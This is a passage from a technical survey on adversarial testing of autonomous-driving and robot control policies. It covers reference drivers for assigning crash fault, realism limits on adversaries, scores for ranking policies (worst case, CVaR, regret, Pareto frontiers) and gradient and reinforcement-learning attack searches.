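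A reference controller gives a more direct test. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, record the adversary's motion in a crash and replay it with a standard model of a careful driver in place of the tested one. The crash counts against the tested system only if the reference driver avoids it. They applied this check to crashes from four methods of generating adversarial traffic, including their own, CARS:

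| Method | Crashes the reference driver avoided | Time steps in which the adversary exceeded physical limits |
|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 36.4% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 73.1% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 12.9% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 0.04% |

For every STRIVE crash that the reference driver could avoid, there were about 13 that it could not. A tester who counted every crash would have blamed the tested system for both kinds. The researchers designed CARS to produce avoidable crashes, so its high figure is less surprising.

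The result also depends on the reference driver. Two other driver models avoided 79.7 and 97.1 percent of the CARS crashes, and all three models avoided the same 73.8 percent. The models can brake but not steer, which may be why the main one avoided only 57.5 percent of crashes at roundabouts.

Regulators use similar reference drivers. The first global rules for fully automated vehicles require them to drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). An earlier rule, UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, describes two models of a competent and careful driver. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested both on 38 real near-crashes in which another car cut in. One model waits 1.15 seconds to brake after it detects the other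 car leaving its normal position in its lane. It typically braked half a second later than the human drivers had, and it crashed in three cases where they had not. The second model typically braked 0.7 seconds earlier than the humans and never crashed, but it once reacted to a car two lanes away.

Using the late model as the reference would excuse policies for crashes that ordinary drivers avoid, while using the early one could count crashes that no human would avoid against them. Xiao and colleagues use the early model as their main reference, so their figure of 88.7 percent may overstate the share of crashes that a person could have prevented. Running both models shows whether a ranking of policies depends on this choice.

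Testers must also decide when the reference driver takes over. Zeng and colleagues don't let the tested car respond until 0.6 seconds after an attack becomes observable, and they require that a collision-free path exist from then on. Their program uses the attacker's later actions to find this path, so they also check whether a fixed braking response would have worked. *RiskStage* (2026) similarly keeps a scene only if the recorded driving ends in a crash that some feasible change of speed or sideways position would avoid. A late takeover suits designing test scenes, but it can be too lenient for comparing policies. A follower that tailgates may be unable to avoid a crash once the leader brakes, and the crash would not count against it even though its tailgating was the cause. Starting the reference driver at the beginning of the rollout avoids this problem.

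The same method works for robots. When Belov and colleagues moved the hatch by 4 centimetres, a scripted expert that knew the hatch's position opened it in 30 of 30 rollouts, so the policy's 90 failures were avoidable. But a reference controller's failure does not prove that the task was impossible, because another tested policy may succeed at it. With a delay in the motors, the expert succeeded in only 16 of 30 rollouts, while the policy succeeded in all 90.

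### Fault rules

Some tests assign fault by a fixed rule instead of a replay. UN Regulation 157, as reproduced by the legal research service Lexploria, contains one such rule. It requires an automated car to avoid another car that cuts in if that car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds and other conditions are met. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) excludes head-on collisions and collisions in which another vehicle hits the tested car from behind. Zeng and colleagues also excuse the tested car when another car hits it from behind.

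Such rules are easy to apply, but they can hide real faults. A policy that brakes hard for no reason can cause a collision from behind, which would never be counted under a rule that always assigns fault to the rear car. Reporting these collisions separately keeps them in the results.

### Keeping the adversary realistic

Hard limits are the simplest way to keep an adversary realistic. Xiao and colleagues treat a car's motion as infeasible if it accelerates or brakes at more than 7 metres per second squared, accelerates sideways at more than 3 metres per second squared, or changes its acceleration faster than 12.65 metres per second cubed. Discarding scenes that break such limits can remove much of the evidence. After the researchers did this, only 25 percent of the avoidable crashes remained for a version of CARS with a simpler adversary, compared with 97 percent for the full version.

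Motion within these limits can still be very unlike ordinary driving. A likelihood penalty discourages the adversary from choosing manoeuvres that are rare in recorded traffic. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), which introduces a training method called ADV-0, derives the ideal adversary under such a penalty. It chooses a manoeuvre Y with probability

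P(Y) = P₀(Y) · exp(−J(Y)/τ) / Z

where P₀ is the manoeuvre's probability in a model of recorded traffic, J the tested policy's return when it meets Y, and Z a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Here τ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a sudden stop occurs once in 1,000 recorded manoeuvres and lowers the return by 10 points compared with all the others. With τ = 1, the adversary chooses it about 96 percent of the time. With τ = 5, it does so less than 1 percent of the time.

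With the same τ, the adversary moves further from recorded traffic when it can reduce a policy's performance more, so a fragile policy is tested on stranger traffic than a robust one. A fixed limit on the distance from recorded traffic makes the comparison fairer. A later section covers stress tests that search for the most likely failure.

Smoothness limits restrict how fast a disturbance can change. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, point out that a standard adversary could make the wind blow hard from one direction and reverse it at the next time step. They require each disturbance pₜ to satisfy two conditions:

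‖pₜ‖ ≤ ε and ‖pₜ₊₁ − pₜ‖ ≤ ε̄

In most of their tests, ε̄ was one fifth of ε. Setting ε̄ above 2ε would have no effect, because two disturbances within ε of zero can differ by at most 2ε. *TCRL* (2026) adjusts the second limit during the run according to the size of the previous disturbance.

The smoothness limit made some attacks more effective. One simulated robot, trained with an earlier robust method, stayed upright under standard attacks but tended to fall to one side under smooth ones. Looser rules led to a weaker search, as they did when the lead car had a wider speed range in the 2020 experiment. Liang and colleagues suggest that the limit helps by leaving the adversary fewer options to search.

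### Are worst cases too implausible to matter?

Critics object that adversarial testing ranks policies by events that will never happen. For example, a normal driver in the lead car does not time their braking to exploit one particular network. Designing for such an opponent can also make a policy too cautious, as Liang and colleagues note for disturbances that change abruptly.

Part of this objection applies to the budget rather than the method, because the tester can use the limits and checks above to exclude disturbances that are physically impossible or that no controller could survive. Some hazards also involve real opponents, such as a person who tampers with a sensor, and a deliberate search for the worst case is the realistic way to test for those hazards.

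Rare events also become common when many machines are in use. If a dangerous situation arises once in a million hours of driving, a fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive an hour a day will encounter it about every ten days. An implausible attack can also expose a flaw that matters in ordinary conditions. The lead cars that made the imitation network crash in 2020 drove strangely, but the network's tendency to accelerate toward a slowing car would be dangerous in normal traffic too.

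There is some evidence that generated attacks resemble real hazards. ADV-0 tested driving policies on rare, dangerous situations from real recordings. Policies trained against its adversary had near misses in 63 percent of cases, compared with 90 percent for policies trained only on recorded traffic. This result supports using adversaries to train policies more directly than it supports using them to rank policies.

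### How the rules can change the ranking

The same researchers compared a rule-based driver with one trained by reinforcement learning, using recorded traffic and eight kinds of adversary. The learned driver crashed less often in recorded traffic and against six of the adversaries, but more often against AdvTrajOpt and SEAL. The table shows five of the nine tests:

| Traffic | Crash rate, rule-based driver | Crash rate, learned driver |
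|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 19.0% | 16.8% |
| GOOSE | 24.5% | 13.9% |
| ADV-0 | 45.8% | 40.7% |
| AdvTrajOpt | 26.9% | 29.0% |
| SEAL | 36.7% | 37.6% |

The two reversals are small, and the results have no margins of error, so the reversals may be due to chance. The adversaries differ in how they search as well as in what they may do. Still, testing with only GOOSE would have shown a large advantage for the learned driver, while testing with only SEAL would have shown none.

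Other rankings are more stable. The researchers also compared five ways of training a driver, with each method's results averaged over six learning algorithms, in recorded traffic and against four adversaries. The order by crash rate was the same in all five tests, except that the third and fourth methods swapped places twice, when their rates differed by 0.2 percentage points or less.

A rule about what the adversary may change can also affect the size of a policy's lead without reversing it. Liang and colleagues let an adversary alter the motor commands of a simulated humanoid robot. Their own policy beat the best alternative by 17 percent under standard attacks and by 40 percent under smooth ones. They had trained it against smooth attacks, so the second test favoured it.

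Whether unavoidable failures count can affect a comparison as much as the adversary's limits do. Suppose policy A crashes 40 times and policy B 25 times in the same number of rollouts, and a reference driver could have avoided 10 of A's crashes and 22 of B's. B then ranks above A if all crashes count, but below it if only avoidable ones do. Testers who decide which crashes count before seeing any results cannot pick the rule that favours their own policy.

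## Choosing the number by which policies are ranked

An adversarial test produces many returns for each policy, which must be reduced to one number before the policies can be ranked. Researchers use at least six such scores, and each can rank the policies differently on the same test results. In the table, J(π) is a policy's expected return in ordinary conditions, J(π, ν) is its expected return against adversary ν, B is the budget, and c is the return below which a run counts as a failure.

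| Score | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Found worst case | Ŵ(π, B) = lowest J(π, ν) among the adversaries tried within B | How badly did the policy do at this budget? |
| Drop | J(π) − Ŵ(π, B) | How much did the attack cost this policy? |
| Smallest failing disturbance | ε*(π) = smallest budget at which some adversary pushes the return below c | How large a disturbance does failure take? |
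| Failure probability | P(return < c), with conditions drawn from a stated distribution | How often does the policy fail? |
| CVaR | Average return over the worst fraction α of cases | How bad are the bad cases? |
| Regret | Largest value, over all ν within B, of [best J(π′, ν) of any policy π′ − J(π, ν)] | How much better could another policy have done under the same attack? |

### A policy with one rare failure

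Suppose policy A returns 100 in 99 percent of operating conditions and 0 in the other 1 percent, while policy B always returns 90. A ranks first by mean return, 99 to 90. An adversary allowed to choose the condition picks one in which A returns 0, so B ranks first under adversarial testing, 90 to 0.

The ranking by failure probability depends on c. If c is 50, meaning a return below 50 counts as a failure, A fails in 1 percent of runs and B never fails. If c is 95, A still fails in 1 percent of runs but B fails in all of them. *Policy Validation*, a chapter of a 2022 textbook on decision-making, calculates the probability of a collision by scoring each rollout 1 if it ends in a collision and 0 otherwise, then taking the expected value. This works well for events that either happen or don't, but it leaves out how bad a failure is. For example, a car that scrapes a kerb once in 1,000 trips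 has the same collision rate as a car that hits a pedestrian equally often. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) raises this objection to safety rules that only limit the probability of exceeding some cost.

CVaR, short for conditional value at risk, covers the range between the mean and the worst case. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a definition for returns, which in slightly different notation is

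CVaR(α) = (1/α) ∫ q(u) du, for u from 0 to α

Here q(u) is the smallest z such that a run returns z or less with probability at least u. With 1,000 equally likely runs and α = 10 percent, CVaR is the mean of the 100 lowest returns. For policy A these are ten zeros and ninety returns of 100, which average 90. For any α above 1 percent, A's CVaR is 100 × (α − 0.01)/α, while B's is 90 for every α.

| Worst fraction α | CVaR of A | CVaR of B | Ranks first |
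|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 90 | B |
| 5% | 80 | 90 | B |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | tie |
| 20% | 95 | 90 | A |
| 100% (the mean) | 99 | 90 | A |

A percentile is a poor substitute for CVaR. The fifth percentile of policy A's returns is 100 because all of its failures lie below that percentile, so ranking by fifth percentile would put A first without accounting for its failures.

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) proves that a policy's CVaR equals the lowest expected return that a limited adversary can cause. The adversary can change the probability of each step in a run, but it cannot make any complete run more than 1/α times as likely as before. With α = 10 percent, it can raise A's probability of failure tenfold, from 1 to 10 percent, which lowers A's expected return to 90. The adversary can make rare conditions common but cannot introduce new ones.

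### What the worst fraction is a fraction of

In the example, the worst 10 percent refers to operating conditions, weighted by how often they occur. Andam and colleagues instead average over the worst fraction α of attackers, each trained with different settings. On one simulated walking robot, two of their policies swapped order at α = 2 percent. A later section covers these tests.

The two kinds of CVaR measure different things, because a set of attackers has no natural frequencies. Suppose a tester tries 100 attackers against a policy. Five reduce its return to 0 and the others leave it at 1,000, so the CVaR over the worst 5 percent is 0. If the tester adds 100 attackers that do nothing, the worst 5 percent becomes ten attackers and the CVaR rises to 500, although the policy hasn't changed. CVaR over attackers therefore does not measure how often a machine will fail in use, and it can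 only compare policies tested against the same set of attackers.

Returns also vary between runs against a single attacker. Andam and colleagues report the attacker that did the most damage, but they summarize its runs by the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half. The score therefore reflects the worst attacker but excludes the worst runs against it. Policy A's interquartile mean, for example, would be 100, because its zeros fall in the discarded lowest quarter.

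The fraction can also apply to a quantity other than the return. Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications*, compared four neural networks that keep a simulated car in its lane. They measured how far each run's recorded motion could shift before breaking a stated rule. If a car must stay within 1 metre of the lane's centre and never drifts more than 0.7 metres, its margin is 0.3 metres. They selected the least risky network by the worst fraction of these margins. The method distinguishes a near miss from a comfortable success, but a margin in recorded motion does not show how the network would have reacted to an actual disturbance.

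### Returns that cross as the budget grows

Suppose an adversary may falsify a car's speed reading by up to ε metres per second. Policy C has a worst-case return of 100 − 15ε. Policy D has a worst-case return of 85 when ε is at most 3, but larger errors can make it lose control, and its worst-case return drops to 0.

| Budget ε (m/s) | Policy C | Policy D | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92.5 | 85 | C |
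| 2 | 70 | 85 | D |
| 4 | 40 | 0 | C |

A tester who reports results for a single budget could make either policy look better without giving a false figure. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, tested four image classifiers trained to resist attacks and found that their ranking changed with the budget. When the adversary could change each colour value by 1/255 of its range, one classifier had the lowest error rate, at 38 percent. At 8/255 it had the highest, at 92 percent, and the classifier that had ranked third had the lowest, at 73 percent. The same problem arises with control policies.

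A very large budget can also hide differences. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness*, attacked three policies that balance a pole on a cart for up to 500 points. At steps of its choice, the adversary could force the action with the lowest estimated value. With a budget of ten forced actions, all three policies lost almost everything, since seven or eight were enough. With a budget of five, their losses were far apart:

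| Training algorithm | Points lost, budget of five | Forced actions needed for near-total loss |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 462.5 | 6.95 |
| PPO2 | 268.2 | 7.72 |
| A2C | 224 | 8.71 |

The last column is a version of the smallest disturbance that makes a policy fail, and here it ranks the policies in the same order as the losses. *The Faults in Our Pi Stars* (2018), a survey of attacks on reinforcement learning, notes that researchers often measure a policy's robustness by the smallest ε at which an attack succeeds. The next section covers the equivalent for a walking robot, which is the weakest push that makes it fall.

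This score removes the need to choose a budget, but the tester has to define failure. If failure means a return below 50, policy C withstands errors of up to 3.33 metres per second and policy D only 3, so C ranks first. If failure instead means a return below 80, C withstands only 1.33 and D ranks first. A definition of failure is usually easier to defend than a budget when the task supplies it, as with a fall or a collision. The score still depends on the search, because finding that an error of 3 metres per second causes a crash does not rule out a crash at 2.

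Reporting the whole curve avoids both choices. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) argues that the evaluation of classifiers should be based on such curves, and it traces them with attacks that look for the smallest successful disturbance to each input. A tester of control policies can trace the whole curve by searching once from each starting condition for the smallest disturbance that makes the policy fail. If the smallest one found is above 2 metres per second for 15 of 20 starts, the curve is at 75 percent for a budget of 2 metres per second. If one policy's curve is above the other's at every budget, the choice of budget does not affect the ranking.

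### Why a small drop can flatter a policy

Behzadan and Hsu call the difference between a policy's normal return and its return under attack "adversarial regret". *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues, 2023) also defines regret as a policy's value without an adversary minus its value with one. Both definitions compare a policy only with itself, so "drop" is a clearer name than "regret".

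Ranking policies by how much their return drops under attack can favor a policy that does nothing. Suppose a car that never leaves its parking space returns 10 with or without an attack, while a useful policy falls from 100 to 60. The parked car ranks first because its return doesn't drop, although the useful policy, after losing 40 percent, is still 50 points ahead. Majumdar and Pavone argue that any sensible measure of risk must satisfy monotonicity, which means that if one robot does at least as badly as another in every possible outcome, the measure must not rate it as less risky. The drop violates this condition because it favors the parked car, which scores lower both with and without an attack.

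Another defect of the relative drop is that it depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. Adding 100 points to every return reduces the useful policy's relative drop from 40 to 20 percent, even though the policy drives exactly as before. If normal returns are zero or negative, as in the pendulum task described earlier, the percentage has no sensible meaning.

Andam and colleagues' results for the simulated robot HalfCheetah show the problem in practice. Each row is a training method, and Advis is their own method.

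| Training method | Normal return | Lowest return under attack | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radial | 4,054 | 4,028 | 0.6% |
| Advis | 4,781 | 4,111 | 14% |
| SA-Reg | 4,903 | 3,796 | 23% |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 | 1,934 | 55% |
| SA-ATLA | 5,401 | 343 | 94% |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 | −89 | 102% |

Radial has by far the smallest drop, but Advis has a return 727 points higher without an attack. Under attack, Advis leads by only 83 points, and both methods have standard deviations above 500, so the two are better described as tied there.

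The share of attacks that change a policy's action can be similarly misleading, because a few changed actions at bad moments can do more harm than many at other times. In an example from Belaire and colleagues, five policies drove on a simulated highway, and each scored about 22 when undisturbed. Attacks changed the Radial policy's action only 5 percent of the time, the lowest rate of the five, but its score fell to 4.16, also the lowest. Attacks changed the action of one of the researchers' own policies 60 percent of the time, but it still scored 20.1, the highest.

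### Regret against the best achievable result

Some attacks are harder to withstand than others. Suppose one attack makes the road so slippery that no policy could return more than 40, and the tested policy returns 35. Another attack falsifies the speed reading, and the policy returns 60 where the best possible policy would return 95. The worst-case return is 35 and comes from the slippery road, where the policy was close to the best possible. Regret is the gap between the best possible return and the policy's own. It is 5 on the slippery road and 35 under the false speed reading, so the worst-case regret comes from the attack where a better policy would have made a large difference. Regret therefore extends the previous section's check for avoidable crashes to returns of any size.

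In the first example, suppose the highest possible return is 100 in ordinary conditions and 90 in the rare one. If the adversary chooses the condition, A's largest regret is 90 and B's is 10.

The best achievable return under each attack is rarely known. Testers can substitute the best result among the tested policies or that of a reference controller, but this makes the regret look too small if a better policy exists. It also means that adding a policy to the comparison can change the order of the others:

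| Policy | Return under attack 1 | Return under attack 2 | Largest regret, only E and F tested | Largest regret, all three tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 50 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| F | 70 | 65 | 15 | 30 |
| G | 40 | 95 | not tested | 30 |

When policies are ranked by regret, F no longer ranks above E once G is included, because G achieves a return of 95 under the second attack. Including G doesn't change the worst-case returns of E and F, which are 50 and 65. A ranking by regret should therefore name the policies or reference controller against which regret is measured.

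### Combining normal and worst-case performance

The tester can set a floor, exclude every policy whose worst return found in testing is below it, and rank the rest by normal return. In the HalfCheetah table, Advis ranks first with a floor of 4,000, SA-Reg with a floor of 3,000, and SA-ATLA with a floor of 300. A policy's true worst case may be lower than the one the search found, so a policy may clear the floor only because the search was weak.

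A floor also helps to compare systems with adjustable settings. *Policy Validation* describes a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Making the system more cautious reduces collisions but makes it change its advice more often. At the same level of safety, a policy found by optimization changed its advice less often than simple rules based on distance and time. Comparing each system at only one setting might not have shown whether a policy was better or just more cautious.

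A weighted sum gives each policy the score

S = w · J(π) + (1 − w) · Ŵ(π, B)

S is a policy's expected return if a fraction 1 − w of its runs face the worst attack found and the rest take place under ordinary conditions. For HalfCheetah, Advis has the highest S when w is below 0.72, SA-Reg when it is between 0.72 and 0.84, and WocaR-RL when it is above 0.84. WocaR-RL is the best choice only if fewer than about 16 percent of runs come under attack.

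Belaire and colleagues use a related formula in training one of their policies, which subtracts β times an approximate regret from the policy's value. With the exact drop in place of their approximation, the score becomes

J − β(J − Ŵ) = (1 − β)J + βŴ

This is the same weighted sum with w = 1 − β. If β is greater than 1, the weight on normal performance is negative, so if two policies have the same worst case, the one that does worse in normal conditions gets the higher score.

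SA-ATLA does not rank first at any weight, although no other policy in the table beats it on both measures. When w is below 0.84, Advis or SA-Reg scores higher, and when w is above 0.84, WocaR-RL does. To show such compromises, a tester can report the Pareto frontier, the set of policies that no other policy beats on every measure. For HalfCheetah, this set contains Advis, SA-Reg, SA-ATLA and WocaR-RL. It excludes PA-ATLA and Radial, though Radial only by the narrow margin under attack. The frontier needs no weight or floor, but the tester must still choose among the policies on it, and it usually excludes fewer policies as the number of measures grows.

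### Ranking by the worst case alone

The main argument for using only the worst case is that it needs no probabilities. Testers often don't know how common a hazard is, and an opponent can choose the moment of attack. A good normal score also doesn't guarantee a good worst case. *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2021) proves that in some tasks with two possible environments, the best policy for one environment has a worst case about as bad as an arbitrary policy's. The gap between its worst case and that of the most robust policy grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on later rewards, as does the largest possible return. The proof doesn't show how common such tasks are.

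The usual objection to ranking policies by their worst case is that it rewards excessive caution. Majumdar and Pavone note that a car whose goal is never to crash would never leave the garage. In *Multi-Objective Approaches to Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Parameters*, Scheftelowitsch, Buchholz and colleagues (2017) point out that preparing for an unlikely worst case can reduce performance in other cases. They consider the worst, average and best cases together.

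Ranking policies by their worst case also leaves many ties. Two followers may both crash when the leader brakes as hard as it can, while only one copes with moderate braking. In *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) propose choosing, among the policies with the best worst-case return, one that also does as well as possible when conditions are not fully adversarial. They proved that such a policy always exists in the class of problems they studied. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a set of possible environments. No policy can do better in every environment than one with the best worst case, but another may do equally well in some environments and better in the rest.

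These objections are strong enough that policies should rarely be ranked by their worst-case score alone. Setting a minimum worst-case score, or reporting that score next to the normal return, keeps most of the protection and shows when a policy is safe only because it does very little.

### Matching the score to the decision

If an attacker might tamper with a sensor, the most relevant score is the worst-case return over the disturbances the attacker could cause, because the attacker chooses when to strike. If the size of the disturbance is uncertain, the smallest disturbance that makes the policy fail is more useful. For example, a company that buys a robot before it knows how heavy the loads will be can compare this number with the loads it later measures.

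For a fleet of cars in well-understood traffic, failure probability is a suitable measure if the failures are similarly severe. A later section explains how many trials it takes to estimate. If the failures range from scratches to deaths, CVaR over operating conditions is better, provided the returns reflect how much worse a death is. Majumdar and Pavone suggest stating costs in money for this reason. They also note that in 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, replaced a percentile with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk.

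Regret is useful for deciding whether to replace a policy, because it shows how much a better one could gain under the same attacks. The drop is mainly useful to developers, who can use it to separate the effect of the attack from weaknesses the policy already had. It should not be used to choose which of two policies to deploy unless their normal returns are equal, in which case it ranks them in the same order as the worst case.

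## Searching for each policy's worst case

The worst case found, the drop, the smallest failing disturbance and the regret all depend on how well the tester searches. The available search methods depend on what the adversary may change and whether the tester can read the policy's weights.

### Gradient attacks on single observations

A tester who has a network's weights can calculate its gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes with each input. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts every input by the full budget in the direction that does more harm. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula that in slightly different notation is

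x* = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

Here x is the true observation, x* is the false one, and L measures harm, usually by how far the policy's action departs from its normal action. The sign function reduces each entry in the gradient to its sign, +1 or −1.

Suppose a car-following policy sets its acceleration to 0.5(h − 2) − 0.1c, where h is the headway in seconds and c is the speed at which the gap is closing, in metres per second. An adversary can raise the acceleration by reporting a longer headway and a lower closing speed. With budgets of 0.1 seconds and 0.5 metres per second, the false readings raise it by 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1 metres per second squared. This is the largest increase the budgets allow, because the formula is a weighted sum. A real network's gradient changes as the inputs change, so one large step along the initial gradient can miss the most harmful false reading.

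Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

xₙ₊₁ = clip(xₙ + δ · sign(∇L(xₙ)))

The clip function moves any reading more than ε from its true value back to the limit. With N steps, δ is typically ε/N. At the true observation, the difference from the normal action is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero. The search therefore starts from a point slightly and randomly offset from it.

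These attacks need no training. FGSM needs one gradient calculation per observation and PGD needs N, so a four-second run of a robot that acts 100 times a second takes 400 calculations with FGSM and 8,000 with 20-step PGD. Zhang and Duan's team compared such attacks on a simulated four-legged robot, Aliengo, with the same budget for each and 20 rollouts per attack:

| Attack | Gradient steps per observation | Average reward per step | Loss |
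|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.941 | – |
| Random noise | 0 | 0.927 | 1.5% |
| FGSM | 1 | 0.819 | 13.0% |
| PGD | 10 | 0.734 | 22.0% |
| PGD | 20 | 0.701 | 25.5% |
| DI²-FGSM, a variant that also transforms the input | 20 | 0.674 | 28.4% |
| STAR, a trained adversary | – | 0.622 | 33.9% |

STAR, the researchers' own attack, still uses the gradient to choose the direction of each change, but a trained network sets how much of the budget to use on each reading. Its lead over DI²-FGSM is about twice the standard error, so that lead is less certain than the gap between FGSM and the attacks with more steps.

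The strongest gradient attack can also change with the conditions. The same team tested another robot, ANYmal, on three terrains in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025). Of the eight gradient attacks, a PGD variant called TPGD was the weakest on hills but the second strongest on terrain with obstacles. With only ten rollouts per attack, some of this difference is chance, but running several attacks takes little extra work.

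The choice of L matters as much as the number of steps. Huang and colleagues made the policy's preferred action less likely in their 2017 attacks on video games. The maximal action difference attack tries to change the action as much as possible, whether or not the change is harmful. A critic attack uses a second network, the critic, to estimate the return that will follow each action, and pushes the policy toward the action with the lowest estimate.

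A critic left over from training can be a poor guide for an attack. In the 2021 study by Zhang and colleagues, the critic attack did less harm than random noise on two of the four simulated robots. On HalfCheetah, the standard policy's return was 5,761 under the critic attack and 5,486 under noise. Robust SARSA trains a new critic for the finished policy and makes its estimates less sensitive to small errors in the observation. (SARSA stands for state, action, reward, next state, next action, which are the contents of each training example.) This attack reduced the same policy's return to 489.

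### The most harmful step and the most harmful sequence

All these attacks choose each false observation separately. They can miss the worst case, because a false observation that does little harm now may put the machine in a position where the next one does much more.

Suppose a car-following policy drives for two steps and normally earns 10 points in each. At the first step, the adversary has enough budget to make the policy either brake needlessly or move slightly closer to the car ahead.

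| Follower's action at step 1 | Reward at step 1 | Reward at step 2, no further attack | Lowest reward at step 2, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the gap | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Brakes needlessly | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Closes in slightly | 8 | 10 | −100 (crash) |

An adversary that minimizes the immediate reward makes the follower brake, and the lowest possible total over the two steps is then 4 points. An adversary that makes the follower close in lets it earn 8 points at the first step but causes a crash at the second, for a total of −92.

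A perfect critic would not solve this problem. It estimates the return on the assumption that the policy will run undisturbed from the next step on, so it rates braking at 0 + 10 = 10 and closing in at 8 + 10 = 18, and it too would choose braking. The adversary needs a value that includes its own later attacks:

V(s) = min [r(s, a) + V(s′)], over the actions a that it can induce in situation s

Here r is the policy's reward and s′ is the situation that follows. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) sorted the earlier step-by-step attacks into four types and proved that each type can miss the strongest adversary in some tasks.

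### Adversaries trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can approximate V without a model of the task. SA-RL, the attack that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, works as follows:

1. Freeze the policy and give the adversary network the true observation.
2. The adversary outputs a change for every reading, and the program clips the changes to the budget.
3. The policy acts on the false observation, and the simulator returns the reward r and the next situation.
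4. Store the step with the reward −r, so that the adversary earns what the policy loses.
5. After a batch of steps, update the adversary with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and repeat.

The tester must be able to run the policy but doesn't need its weights. The search takes many rollouts because the adversary starts with no information about the policy or the task. The lead car in the 2020 experiment learned in a similar way, but its reward depended on the headway rather than the follower's return.

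Training can also stall at an attack that no small change improves, although a quite different one would do more harm. Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, therefore use a group of adversaries and take the worst result. Part of their argument is a probability calculation. If a randomly chosen adversary has a chance p of coming close enough to the worst one, then m independent choices include at least one such adversary with probability

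1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

With p = 10 percent, 29 adversaries give a 95 percent chance that at least one succeeds. Nobody knows p for a real policy, and trained adversaries are not random draws, but the formula shows why a single training run is weak evidence of robustness. Zhang and colleagues attacked each of their policies with hundreds of adversaries.

### Choosing an action, then an observation that causes it

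SA-RL becomes harder as the observation grows. The simulated robot Ant has 111 readings but only eight motor commands, and a camera image can contain more than 100,000 numbers. Sun and colleagues divide the work in an attack called PA-AD. A trained network, the "director", looks at the situation and picks the action it wants the policy to take. A gradient search, the "actor", then looks for the false observation within the budget that brings the policy's action closest to that target:

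minimize |π(x*) − â|, over all x* within ε of x

Here â is the director's target. Only the director needs training, and for Ant it learns to choose eight numbers instead of 111. Sun and colleagues proved that, for tasks with finitely many situations and actions, the best possible director paired with an exact actor is a worst-case adversary. In practice both the director and the actor are approximate, and the actor needs the policy's weights.

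The division helped most when the policy's input was images. In the video game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, a standard network scored 21 when undisturbed. PA-AD reduced its score to −21, while SA-RL, with as much training, reduced it only to 20. The results were closer on simulated robots with few sensor readings. PA-AD reduced the return on Ant to −2,580, compared with −872 for SA-RL, but SA-RL did better on HalfCheetah, reducing the return to −660, compared with −356 for PA-AD.

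The choice between the two attacks can decide a ranking. Sun and colleagues tested a policy from ATLA, a method that trains a policy and an SA-RL adversary in alternation, and one from PA-ATLA, which does the same with PA-AD. The table shows mean returns over 50 rollouts:

| Robot | SA-RL attack: ATLA | SA-RL attack: PA-ATLA | PA-AD attack: ATLA | PA-AD attack: PA-ATLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,772 | 1,529 | 1,232 | 2,521 |
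| Walker2d | 3,663 | 3,450 | 1,224 | 2,248 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,058 | 4,872 | 2,576 | 3,840 |
| Ant | 3,765 | 3,694 | 220 | 2,986 |

On all four robots, each policy ranked first against the kind of attack it had trained with. ATLA led by at most 243 points under SA-RL, while PA-ATLA led by more than 1,000 under PA-AD. Ranking the policies by their lower result puts PA-ATLA first on every robot. A tester who used only SA-RL would have ranked ATLA first and overstated its worst-case score on Ant by more than 3,500 points.

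### Searching scenes and starting conditions

Some disturbances, such as the road friction, the weight of a load or the position of an object, are fixed before the rollout begins. The adversary chooses a short list of numbers once, and the tester can treat the rollout as a function that turns those numbers into a return. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, since five quantities with ten values each require 100,000 rollouts.

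An evolutionary search starts with a random set of conditions, say 50, and runs the policy in each. It keeps the few with the lowest returns, makes new conditions by combining them and changing them slightly at random, and repeats. Forty rounds would take 2,000 rollouts. Cyranka and colleagues used this type of search to find starting states from which their pendulum controllers failed.

Bayesian optimization suits slow simulators and real machines, where each rollout is expensive. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, which predicts the return μ for any untested condition and the uncertainty σ of that prediction. The next rollout uses the condition with the lowest value of

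μ − κσ

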